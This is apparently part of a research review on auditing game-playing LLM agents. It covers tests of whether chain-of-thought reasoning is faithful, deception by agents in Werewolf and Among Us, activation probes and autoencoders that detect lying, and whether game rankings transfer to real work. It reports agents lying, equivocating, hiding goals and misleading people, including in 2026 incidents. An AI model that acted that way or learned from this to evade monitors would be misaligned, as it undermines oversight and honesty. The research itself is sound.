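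Auditors also tend to overlook what an explanation leaves out. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested language-model judges on mathematical reasoning in which the researchers had planted errors or deleted steps. The judges consistently overrated the completeness of reasoning with missing steps. In poker, a judge with this weakness might accept a fluent explanation that omits what the opponent's bet means.

The same method would work for games. An evaluator could take sound explanations, swap the action in some, change a card in others, and delete the discussion of the bet in the rest. The share of each kind of alteration that the auditor catches would show which of its verdicts are reliable.

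False alarms matter as much as missed errors, because real contradictions may be rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 decisions contradict the agent's conclusion, and an auditor catches 90% of contradictions but also flags 5% of consistent decisions. It will flag 18 real contradictions and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its reports will be wrong. Using a program to read the decision line avoids these false alarms and leaves the auditor only the questions a program can't answer.

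### Why consistent reasons may not be the real ones

An agent can pass every check even if the reason it gives did not affect its action. Suppose it holds the queen in Kuhn poker, writes that a bet usually means a king, concludes that it should fold, and folds. The reason is true, folding is a reasonable conclusion, and the action matches, but the agent might have folded whatever it had written. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a judge sees only whether the reasoning appears to support an answer, not whether the model used it.

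To find out whether the reasoning matters, an evaluator has to change something and see whether the action follows. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Each has a version for the folded queen:

- Early answering: ask for the action without any reasoning. If the agent folds anyway, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
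- Added mistakes: change the text to "A bet usually means a jack" and let the agent continue. An agent that relies on this sentence should now call.
- Paraphrasing: express the same reason in other words. The action should stay the same.
- Filler: replace the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length. If the agent still folds, the content of the reasoning made no difference.

An agent with a king should call with or without reasoning, so an unchanged action may only mean that the decision was easy. An agent that reads "A bet usually means a jack" may fold because it noticed and corrected the mistake, not because it ignored the text.

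Another approach is to add a cue that shouldn't matter and, if it changes the agent's decision, check whether the agent's explanation mentions it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), earlier work found that reasoning models mentioned a hint they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases, and another study measured faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. In games, the order in which legal actions are listed can serve as the cue, since it can change what a model does. If an agent calls when "call" is listed first and folds when "fold" is listed first, but gives a poker reason each time, its explanations omit the effect of the order.

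Written reasoning can still influence actions. In their grid experiments, Okcu and colleagues took part of the reasoning from one decision, inserted it into another, and made the model choose immediately. The model's choice followed the inserted reasoning. Editing the model's activations during the reasoning gave much less control over the action. The text therefore affected the model's choices in that setting, although this doesn't show that every stated reason contributed.

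*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning, so an evaluator cannot measure it once and treat it as a fixed trait of the model. A model that gives faithful reasons for simple decisions in Kuhn poker may not do so in full-size poker.

Evaluators need these tests even when an agent gets good results. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across the models and datasets it tested. It did find that models were less certain of answers that depended on reasoning steps that should have been irrelevant, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. If the same holds in games, an evaluator with a limited budget should start with the decisions where an agent's action changes when the same prompt is repeated.

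## Testing for deception in games with hidden roles

Social-deduction games such as Werewolf and Among Us require players to talk, unlike Game Arena's poker matches, where agents can't send each other messages. Players talk to work out who holds which secret role, and some can win only by misleading the others. The game program assigns the roles, so an evaluator can check whether a claim such as "I'm the Seer" is true.

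The evaluator can also compare what a player writes privately with what it tells the group. In Game Arena's Werewolf harness, each reply has one field for reasoning that the other players never see and another for the public message, vote or other action.

### Bluffs, false statements and misleading statements

| Behaviour | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading action | A poker player bets with a jack | The hand was weak, but the bet asserted nothing |
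| Honest mistake | A Villager says that player 5 is a Werewolf, and is wrong | The claim was false, but the Villager couldn't have known |
| Knowing falsehood | A Werewolf says, "I'm the Seer" | The claim was false, and the prompt had told the player its role |
| Misleading truth | A killer points out that someone else was near the body | The claim was true, so the evaluator needs evidence of its purpose |

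Bluffing with a jack is part of equilibrium play in Kuhn poker, so an agent's bluffing rate is evidence about its strategy but not about whether its statements are honest.

Researchers define lying and deception in different ways. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect. They define deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead and gain an advantage, which would include a poker bluff. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look only for statements that the model believes are false. This is easier to check, but it leaves out true statements meant to mislead.

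An agent's private reasoning can help show whether a remark was meant to mislead. In one of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, a Llama 3.3 agent that had secretly killed another player wrote that commenting on other players' movements might make the group suspect those players. It then told the group that the orange player had gone to a room called Weapons and "seemed to disappear". The remark may have been accurate, but the private text suggests it was meant to mislead. This is evidence of intent but not proof, because an agent's written reasons aren't always its real ones.

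### Werewolf in Game Arena

Each of Game Arena's Werewolf games has two Werewolves, who know each other's roles, and six players on the village side: a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers. Every night the Doctor protects one player, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Werewolves choose someone to kill. During the day the survivors talk for up to two rounds and vote to exile a player, whose role the moderator then reveals. The village wins by exiling both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

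Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first had to rebalance the rules of Werewolf, which favored the village. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight parts in 500 games, the village won 73% of them. The Seer could announce its role at once and the Doctor could then protect it every night, so the Werewolves could do little to stop them. The researchers prevented the Doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, removed random exile after a tied vote, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The village's win rate fell to 57%.

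Eight models then played 31,472 games. A plain win rate would partly reflect which roles a model happened to get, so the researchers computed each model's win rate in each role and combined the results through a second, imaginary game. Two players in this game each pick a model and try to pick the one with the higher win rate in a given role. A third player picks the role and tries to make the gap as large as possible. Suppose model A wins 60% of its games as the Seer and model B wins 45%, while both win 50% as a Villager. The third player would pick the Seer, because that role separates the two models. A model's rating is its average margin over the match-ups that occur when all three play an equilibrium. (They use a kind of equilibrium that spreads the match-ups over as many models and roles as possible, so that one noisy role doesn't decide the ranking.)

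The ratings ranged from +0.10% for Gemini 3 Pro to −6.78% for GPT-5 mini, which did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were weak more specifically as the Seer, which lowered their ratings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these two models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion.

That explanation is plausible, but the rating can't confirm it because it is calculated from wins and losses. A Seer can fail by keeping quiet, by speaking too early and getting killed, or by telling the truth unconvincingly. An evaluator would have to read the messages to find out which happened. Similarly, a model that wins often as a Werewolf may be a persuasive liar or may choose its victims well.

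Votes are also inconclusive. The models usually agreed on a target during the discussion, so their scores for successful voting were all close to the maximum. A player that has privately identified a Werewolf may also vote for someone else to keep its own role hidden.

### Beliefs and votes

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tried to make such votes easier to interpret. They ran 1,080 nine-player games of Werewolf, each with three Werewolves, and used one DeepSeek model for every player. For each agent, a program kept a running estimate of every other player's role, using only information that the agent was allowed to have.

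The program updates its estimates in log-odds, which are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p. Each event adds an amount

Δ = w × d × c

where w is the weight of that kind of evidence, d is its direction, and c is the credibility of the player it came from. Suppose the program puts the chance that player 5 is a Werewolf at 30%, and another player accuses player 5. With w = 1 and d = 1, an accuser with a credibility of 0.8 raises the chance to 49%, while one with a credibility of 0.2 raises it only to 34%. These numbers are invented. Gao and colleagues also set their weights by hand, so the estimates are a traceable rule of thumb and not a Bayesian posterior.

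In 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, the village side won 20.5% of the time when agents didn't see the estimates and 39.0% when they did. The witch, a village role with one dose of poison, poisoned 22 allies without the estimates and 4 with them. Yet the agents' actions matched the top target in the estimates only 21% of the time.

The 21% combines two very different groups. The match rate was 37% when only the village side saw the estimates and 9% when only the Werewolves saw them. A Werewolf's top suspect is usually a teammate it already knows, so it has good reason not to attack that player. The villagers also had reason to choose someone other than the top suspect, because in the games where only they saw the estimates, the program rated real Werewolves just 4 percentage points more suspicious than other players on average.

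Gao and colleagues call the 21% a lower bound on how much the agents used the estimates, since an agent might also use them to narrow its list of suspects or to speak more cautiously. But the experiment doesn't show that the estimates helped by improving the agents' judgement. Showing them only to the Werewolves raised the village's win rate more (to 31%) than showing them only to the village (to 25%), the opposite of what we would expect if better judgement were the cause. The researchers don't settle on a cause. A stronger instruction to follow the estimates raised the match rate by only three points and didn't improve the results.

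Kingston and colleagues warn against comparing the 21% with their results from five small games, in which Qwen's actions agreed with its stated beliefs 53% of the time. In those games, agents stated their own beliefs, and any action that was a best response counted as agreement. The Werewolf agents saw a program's belief, and only a vote for its single top target counted as agreement. Random actions in the five games would have agreed with Qwen's beliefs 38% of the time, while a random vote among eight other players matches the top target 12.5% of the time. The Werewolf score also counts a sensible deception as a mismatch.

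### The Among Us sandbox

Among Us has a similar structure, but the players also move around a map. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's text version, five Crewmates try to finish a set of tasks while two Impostors try to kill them and pretend to work. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The Crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting both Impostors. The Impostors win by outnumbering the Crewmates or by surviving until the game's limit of 50 steps.

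Eighteen models played 2,054 games. The researchers gave each model one rating as an Impostor, called Deception Elo, and another as a Crewmate, called Detection Elo. Elo ratings come from chess. An Impostor rated R<sub>i</sub> that faces Crewmates with an average rating of R<sub>c</sub> has an expected chance of winning of

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>c</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>)

and its rating then changes by 32 × (result − E), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. An Impostor rated 200 points above the Crewmates should win 76% of the time. It gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

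Reasoning models had much higher Deception Elo than the others but were no better at detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that AI progress is improving deception faster than detection. The ratings are weaker evidence for this than their names suggest, because Deception Elo measures wins, and an Impostor can win through well-timed kills or by running out the clock. Team size also skews the comparison. With two Impostors against five Crewmates, a skilled Crewmate has less influence on the result than a skilled Impostor. Detection Elo would therefore vary less between models even if they differed equally in both skills.

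According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of an earlier hidden-role game called Hoodwinked found that stronger models deceived better mainly because they argued more persuasively, while their actions differed little from those of weaker models. *Lies We Can See* sets Among Us in the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, where agents can mislead by how they move as well as by what they say.

### Labelling deceptive speech

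Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had GPT-4o-mini rate each step of 400 games from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception, and turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels. Crewmates almost never lied, so the labels closely follow the players' roles. A detector could therefore score well by recognising Impostors, even if it couldn't tell their lies from their honest remarks.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 agents and had Gemini label what the agents said in meetings. Of the remarks labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being false. Another 2.2% were outright falsehoods, 0.7% concealed a relevant fact, and Gemini could not classify the rest. If these figures are right, a program that checked statements against the game log would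 miss nearly all the deception in these games.

The labels may exaggerate the difference, though. Milkowski and Weninger list no category for honest speech, so a Crewmate who was unsure what had happened might be labelled as equivocating. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 remarks. But if 2.2% of remarks are falsehoods, a sample that size would contain about one, which is too few to show whether Gemini can recognise lies.

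No type of deception predicted who won. Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so agents speak more often and have more chances to equivocate.

### Detectors inside and outside the game

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested two kinds of detector that read a model's activations. The first was a linear probe, like those Sobotka and colleagues used to look for beliefs about hidden cards. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained their probes on other material, such as questions that the open model Phi-4 answered while pretending to be honest or dishonest, and then applied them to Among Us.

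The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. One probe reached 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. When applied only to an agent's chosen action, without the reasoning before it, the probe scored 0.98 on spoken messages but 0.65 across all actions, most of which involve no speech. It scored 1.00 when the system prompt was also included, but that prompt states the agent's objective, which gives away its role, so the perfect score isn't evidence that the probe detects deception.

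The second detector used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with a short description. A feature described as promoting honesty separated Impostors from Crewmates with an AUROC of 0.97. But a feature described as "contexts involving deception" scored 0.18, far below chance, so the descriptions are a poor guide to which features will work. Changing the best features did not make Impostors more honest. Small changes had no effect, and large ones made the model hallucinate.

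Most of these tests check whether a detector trained elsewhere works in the game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested the reverse and report that probes trained on Among Us also worked on other datasets. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions with correct and incorrect answers, where the probes failed when no prompt told the model to be dishonest. They suspect this happened because a model processing a wrong answer isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

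Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a much larger test outside games. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including the Among Us sandbox. Then they gave agents ordinary computer tasks and told some of them to also carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

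The probes can also detect lies that readers can't. Two models denied having a certain hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but one had been trained to have it. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Among Us transcripts can account for little of this performance, since no source supplied more than 8,000 transcripts, or about 5% of the total.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive runs when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by tool-using agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the deceptive runs when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% at 1%. The deceptive agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed their transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of deception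 in the text and had no access to Gemini's own activations.

### Ability and inclination

Lying well as a Werewolf shows that an agent can lie, but not that it tends to, because the rules make lying part of good play. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe their sandbox as a test of capability, not of propensity. In their post about the sandbox, also titled *Among Us*, they stress that the prompts explain the rules and the objective without telling the agent to lie. This makes the deception less scripted, since the agent has to think of it. But an Impostor that told the truth would lose, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of the game. Game Arena gives a little more direction by telling its Werewolf players to put their team's victory first.

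The same models almost never lie as Crewmates, which suggests that their lying depends on the role. But changing the role changes the agent's instructions, knowledge and incentives all at once, and a Crewmate has little to gain from lying.

To measure inclination, an evaluator needs situations that match in everything except the reason to deceive. Suppose an agent on a repair crew has skipped a safety check, and a teammate asks whether it did the check. The evaluator could run three versions with the same log and the same question:

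| Version | Invented rate of false answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a saboteur and wins if nobody finds out | 85% | Ability to lie when the role calls for it |
| The agent is an ordinary crew member, and admitting the mistake would cost it points | 12% | Inclination to lie when tempted |
| The agent is an ordinary crew member, and nothing depends on the answer | 1% | Mistakes about what happened |

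In this example, the agent's inclination to lie under temptation is about 11 percentage points, the difference between the last two versions. The 85% from the saboteur version doesn't help estimate this inclination, because an agent could play the saboteur perfectly and never lie outside that role. The prompt for the tempted crew member must not hint that deception is the expected way to play. Some runs should also look like ordinary work, because the agent may lie only when it recognises a game.

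Detecting a low rate of false answers takes many trials. If an agent gives none in 200 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (roughly 3 ÷ 200, at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that answered 1,000 such questions a day would give about 15 false answers a day.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use a related comparison to establish what a model believes. They take a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, remove the pressure with the smallest possible change, and ask again. If the answer changes, they treat the new answer as the model's belief and the earlier one as a lie. They applied their probes to open models that lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure. The same pair of prompts could measure how inclined a model is to lie if the pressure were a temptation rather than an instruction, and if the evaluator counted how often the answer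 changed across many ordinary situations.

Their computer tasks also come in matched versions, with and without a hidden side task. The researchers told the agents to do the side task, so these runs test whether a detector works, not how often an agent would choose to deceive. They say models "rarely spontaneously deceive", so they collected lies that models produced in deception games, under instructions or pressure to lie, and in conversations where the assistant had already behaved badly. They also cite incidents in 2026 in which agents working on their own tried to mislead people. Both observations could be true of the same models, since a behaviour that is rare in each run can still occur regularly across millions of runs.

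## How far game results carry over to open-ended work

Most people who deploy language-model agents want them for open-ended work, such as fixing software or negotiating contracts. Three things might transfer from games to this work. A ranking of models transfers if the models that play best also do this work best. A failure transfers if, for example, an agent that ignores the evidence in an opponent's bet also ignores the evidence in a supplier's offer. The method transfers if logging and auditing single decisions is useful in the new task, even when game scores don't predict performance there.

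### GENSTRAT's generated games

Rankings have received the most study, and the largest test is GENSTRAT. Shadarevian and colleagues wrote a generator that builds each game from phases in which players bet, bid in an auction, move simultaneously or look at cards. It uses a random seed to choose the deck, the hand sizes, the betting order, how hands are scored and the conditions for branching. A filter rejects games that run too long, heavily favour one seat or contain many phases that rarely occur. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 produced games that passed, and the researchers chose 50 that differed from each other as much as possible.

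In one of these games, the deck has eight cards and each player holds three. Between betting rounds, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A hand's score is the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. No model can have memorised a strategy for this game, but general knowledge of betting games still helps.

The researchers describe every game on five axes, which they measure by simulating simple players.

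| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between actions depends on who the opponent is |
| Private information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards |
| Precision | How much a small departure from the best action costs |

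Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. After exclusions, the tournament has 40,412 matches of a single deal each, in pairs that let both models play both seats. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know whom they were playing. The researchers then estimated a strength α for each model from the equation

y = α<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> + error

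where y is the chips that model i gained minus the chips that model j gained, and the twelve strengths add up to zero. GPT-6 Astra has a strength of +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B has −2.56, so the expected margin between them is 3.28. That means Astra wins about 1.6 chips per deal and Llama loses the same amount.

The ranking hardly depends on which games are included. Rankings based on random sets of 12 games had a median correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. The scoring method matters more, since counting wins instead of chips gives a ranking that correlates with the published one at only 0.77.

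The gap between the best and worst models grew from 1.8 chips in the third of the games with the lowest temporal contingency to 5.0 chips in the third with the highest, partly because the stakes were larger. On the eight hardest games, the gap was 1.7 times its overall size, or 1.35 times after adjusting for payoff size. Open-ended work also tends to involve long chains of dependent steps, so very short games such as Kuhn poker may understate how much models differ on such work.

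### Predictions for new games

Shadarevian and colleagues tested the ranking on three more sets of games. One set was ten new games from the same generator, for which they fixed their predictions of each model's strength before any match. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.99. Another set was ten generated card games without betting, where strength agreed with the original ranking at 0.83.

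The last set contained six games from outside the betting generator. They were three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a market in which companies compete over several rounds, and a negotiation over a contract with four issues. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for individual games and was 0.95 for all six together. The table ranks the ten models that played these games. Its last column comes from LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer.

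| Model | Strength on the 50 games | Rank on the 50 games | Rank on the six new games | Rank on LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
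| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n³ − n), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. GPT-5.4 moves by two places and four other models move by one, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/990 = 0.95.

The correlations for single games, which range from 0.66 to 0.88, show little beyond the fact that leading models beat weaker ones. Five of the ten models are much stronger than the rest, and a ranking that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each at random would still reach 0.76 on average. The pooled correlation of 0.95 does show more, but pooling obscures large differences between games. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. For a company choosing a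 model to trade in a market, the market result would be more useful than the average.

In the negotiation, the original ranking predicted how much each model earned for itself (0.82) better than how much value the two sides created together (0.54). Much office work rewards finding deals that benefit both sides, but the 50 original games are all zero-sum, so they give a model no reason to look for such deals.

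### General ability

A model might do well in both sets of games just because it is a better model overall. To check, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the correlation with the LMArena score held fixed. For these ten models, LMArena has a rank correlation of 0.72 with the original games and also 0.72 with the six new ones. The partial correlation is therefore

(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72²) = 0.90

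The 95% interval for the six-game version runs from 0.34 to 1.00. The test the researchers planned in advance used only three of the new games and gave 0.98, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.00. They added the six-game version afterwards.

The result depends heavily on two models. GPT-6 Astra is first in both sets of games but fifth on LMArena, while Claude Fable 5.1 is fifth in both sets and first on LMArena. Without them, the same calculation gives 0.69. LMArena is also a weak measure of general ability because it reflects which answers people like. A score for mathematics or long software tasks might explain more of the agreement.

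GENSTRAT shows that a ranking from one family of generated games can predict results in quite different games. But all of those games ran on the same software and came with a written rulebook, so skill at reading rulebooks could contribute to every score. Shadarevian and colleagues leave to future work agentic settings, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

### Chess against poker

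In Game Arena, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro led at chess but lost chips at poker, where GPT-5.2 led. Gemini's chess rating was 1325 and GPT-5.2's was 933, so Gemini should score about 90% in chess games between them. Across nine of the models that played both games, the rank correlation between chess and poker is 0.12. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strength is not consistent across games.

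Several differences between the two studies could explain why their results conflict. GENSTRAT averages over many games, which cancels out a model's luck and its particular strengths. It also includes models as weak as Llama 3.3 70B, while Game Arena chose leading models from five companies, and the ranking of those models changes more easily. Chess has no hidden information, and the chess harness makes the model work out the legal moves. Grok 4 did much worse against GTO Wizard AI, which suggests that Game Arena's poker results also depend on the opponents.

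Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the abilities games require are "directly applicable" to financial strategy, supply-chain planning and disaster response, but their experiments don't test this. A chess ranking predicts little about how well these models play poker, so it is unlikely to predict much about how well they plan supply chains.

### Correlations with other benchmarks

A few researchers have compared results in game-like environments with scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with unexplained rules. An agent first explores a world freely, then has to predict a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule has changed, or reach a goal. AutumnBench includes some strategic games, such as Nim, but it mainly tests how well an agent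 discovers rules.

Across six models, AutumnBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in published software. The correlation was 0.70 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.26 with AIME, a mathematics competition. Warrier and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that skill at learning how an environment works carries over to software engineering.

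General ability could produce the same pattern. Five of the models have scores on AutumnBench, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. The science questions in GPQA Diamond predict the software ranking on SWE-bench Verified as well as AutumnBench does; both correlations are 0.90. AutumnBench's correlation is still 0.87 after controlling for the science score, but an adjustment based on five models is weak evidence. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.50 between AutumnBench and TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, but only for three models. With three models and no ties, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

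Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, compared eight models' results in four video games with their scores on 20 benchmarks. They report positive correlations, and results in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, correlated strongly with mathematics and coding scores. But the three models without extended reasoning all scored zero at Sokoban, and the five reasoning models all scored above zero. Reasoning models are also better at mathematics, so this difference could account for much of the correlation. Comparing four games with 20 benchmarks also gives 80 correlations, and about four would reach the usual significance threshold by chance.

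The harness, which added support for perception and memory, greatly affected these results. In Candy Crush, o3 scored 647 with the harness and 106 without it, while random play averaged 116.5. An evaluator who tested o3 without the harness would have concluded that it played no better than chance, and could have found a different correlation between game scores and coding.

### From a failure in poker to a failure at work

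Evaluators who log decisions usually care more about failures than rankings. Wang argues that a failure researchers can measure in poker is a "candidate mechanism" for problems in settings where nobody can measure it directly, such as simulated societies of agents. Wang reasons that the same models, prompted the same way, take part in both.

Wang uses the poker agent that misapplied its own rule to predict that an agent with an assigned personality might accurately describe itself as cooperative or bold while its actions drift towards a cautious default. Wang doesn't test this hypothesis, but it is useful because someone could look for the drift.

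Using the same model in a game and in open-ended work is weak evidence that its failures will carry over, because small changes to a prompt can alter what the model does. Kingston and colleagues found this when they reversed the options or reworded the prompts. If a failure can disappear within Kuhn poker, an evaluator can't assume it will persist in a contract negotiation.

Similar failures occur in other tasks. In AutumnBench, models often noticed that new observations contradicted a rule they had inferred, but kept using the rule. This resembles how the poker agents updated their beliefs too little in response to later bets.

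Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, an employee earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch. In another, an agent learned which rooms of a haunted inn were safe for which guests, but it assigned rooms without planning ahead and left a later guest without a safe one.

These examples show that similar failures occur in many settings. But poker results transfer only if the models that fail most often in poker also fail most often elsewhere, or if a change that fixes the failure in poker also reduces it elsewhere. Similar failures can have different causes. For example, a poker agent may ignore a bet because it can't interpret bets, while a negotiator may ignore an offer because it has lost track of a long conversation.

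Learn2Play Bench also gives a reason to expect limited transfer. In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. Agents can learn more slowly when this happens, and the slowdown tends to be larger for weaker models. An agent that has trouble carrying a lesson from one version of a game to the next may also behave quite differently in open-ended work than in a game.

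The harness also affects scores here. With Claude Opus 5, average peak scores ranged from 50.7 to 74.5 depending on the harness and how it stored experience. The highest score came from OpenCode, a programming harness that lets the model review its notes and run calculations at any time. An evaluator who finds a failure in a bare poker harness should therefore repeat the test with the harness the agent will use at work.

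### Live markets

Experiments with real money come closer to open-ended work. According to Wang, Claude agents negotiated on behalf of people in Project Deal, Anthropic's marketplace experiment. Telling the agents to bargain more aggressively made little difference to outcomes. Agents running on weaker models got worse results, and the people they represented didn't notice.

Wang sees a parallel with the poker agents, which did not play better when the prompt contained the decision rule. But the agents may have bargained aggressively, as instructed, and earned no more because the tactic is ineffective. To tell this apart from a failure to follow instructions, a researcher would have to read the messages and check whether the agents made tougher offers.

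The weaker agents' poor results in Project Deal fit GENSTRAT's negotiation, in which stronger models earned more. They would also fit any other theory on which better models do better. Project Deal is relevant to auditing because the customers couldn't see their loss. A decision trace that included the other side's lowest acceptable price would have revealed it.

In Alpha Arena, a trading contest that began in 2025, language models traded cryptocurrencies with real money. Trading results are at least as noisy as poker results. Investors often measure skill by the Sharpe ratio, which is a trader's average annual return above a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of that return. After T years, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of S has an average excess return about S × √T standard errors above zero. A good trader with a ratio of 1 therefore needs four years to reach the usual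 threshold of two standard errors. In three weeks, that trader reaches 0.24 standard errors, and an exceptional trader with a ratio of 3 reaches 0.72.

A trading contest of a few weeks can't establish which model trades best, so agreement between its ranking and a poker ranking would be weak evidence that poker results carry over to trading. Duplicate deals and AIVAT reduce the effect of luck on poker results, but they have no direct equivalent in trading, because nobody can rerun a market with the luck reversed or know the probabilities of its events.

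The traders' logs are more useful than their profits because an evaluator can use them to check whether an agent correctly reported its holdings, calculated the size of an order and kept to its own limit on losses. The evaluator can do this without a theory of what the price should have been. These checks could also test transfer directly if the same agents first played a game in which researchers measured the same errors. Neither Project Deal nor Alpha Arena included such a game.

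### Small worlds

The decision theorist Leonard Savage described the underlying difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person chooses among acts, and each act leads to a known consequence in each possible state of the world. In one example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three acts have six consequences to compare.

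Savage called a situation simplified in this way a "small world". A person can use the theory to choose within one, but it is much less help in deciding which states and acts belong in it. A cook who could also go out to buy more eggs, or who doesn't know that one guest is allergic to them, faces a different problem from the one in the table.

Kuhn poker is deliberately simple. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet can call or fold, the opponent holds either the jack or the king, and the rules fix the payoff in every case. Open-ended work doesn't come with the options, possible situations and payoffs laid out like this, and much of the skill lies in deciding what the problem is.

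| Part of a decision trace | Queen facing a bet | Agent repairing a fault in a program |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Fold or call | The agent has to think of them, for example reading old logs or asking the user |
| Hidden facts | The opponent has a jack or a king | The cause may be something nobody has considered |
| Payoff | Chips | People may disagree about whether a quick repair is better than a lasting one |
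| Standard of good play | Call one time in three | An expert's opinion, or tests that cover part of the job |
| What the agent said and did | Logged | Logged |

An evaluator can't calculate regret or exploitability without the standard in the fourth row. An agent that does well in poker may also lack skills the game never required, such as noticing that an important option is missing from the list.

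Savage remarked that chess is too complex for anyone to plan completely in advance. But chess has fixed moves and an agreed result, so a strong program can provide an approximate standard for judging play. A faster computer would not provide one for a software project whose users disagree about what they want, because the project's size is not the only difficulty.

The last row of the table shows why the method carries over to open-ended work better than the scores do. An evaluator can still log the exact prompt, the tools available, the agent's stated reasons and the action that followed. The evaluator can then make the same three checks as in the poker audits: whether the stated facts are true, whether the conclusion follows from them and whether the agent did what it concluded. If an agent writes that all tests passed, the log shows whether it ran them. The evaluator can also still check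 exact rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on deleting files.

Some parts of open-ended work are close to small worlds. Suppose a test costs $50 to run and a fault that reaches customers costs $2,000. If the test would always catch the fault, it is worth running when the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. An agent that puts the chance at 10% and skips the test has contradicted itself, like a poker player who expects a call to be profitable but folds. Before drawing that conclusion, the evaluator should check that the agent had no other reason to skip the test, such as a deadline.

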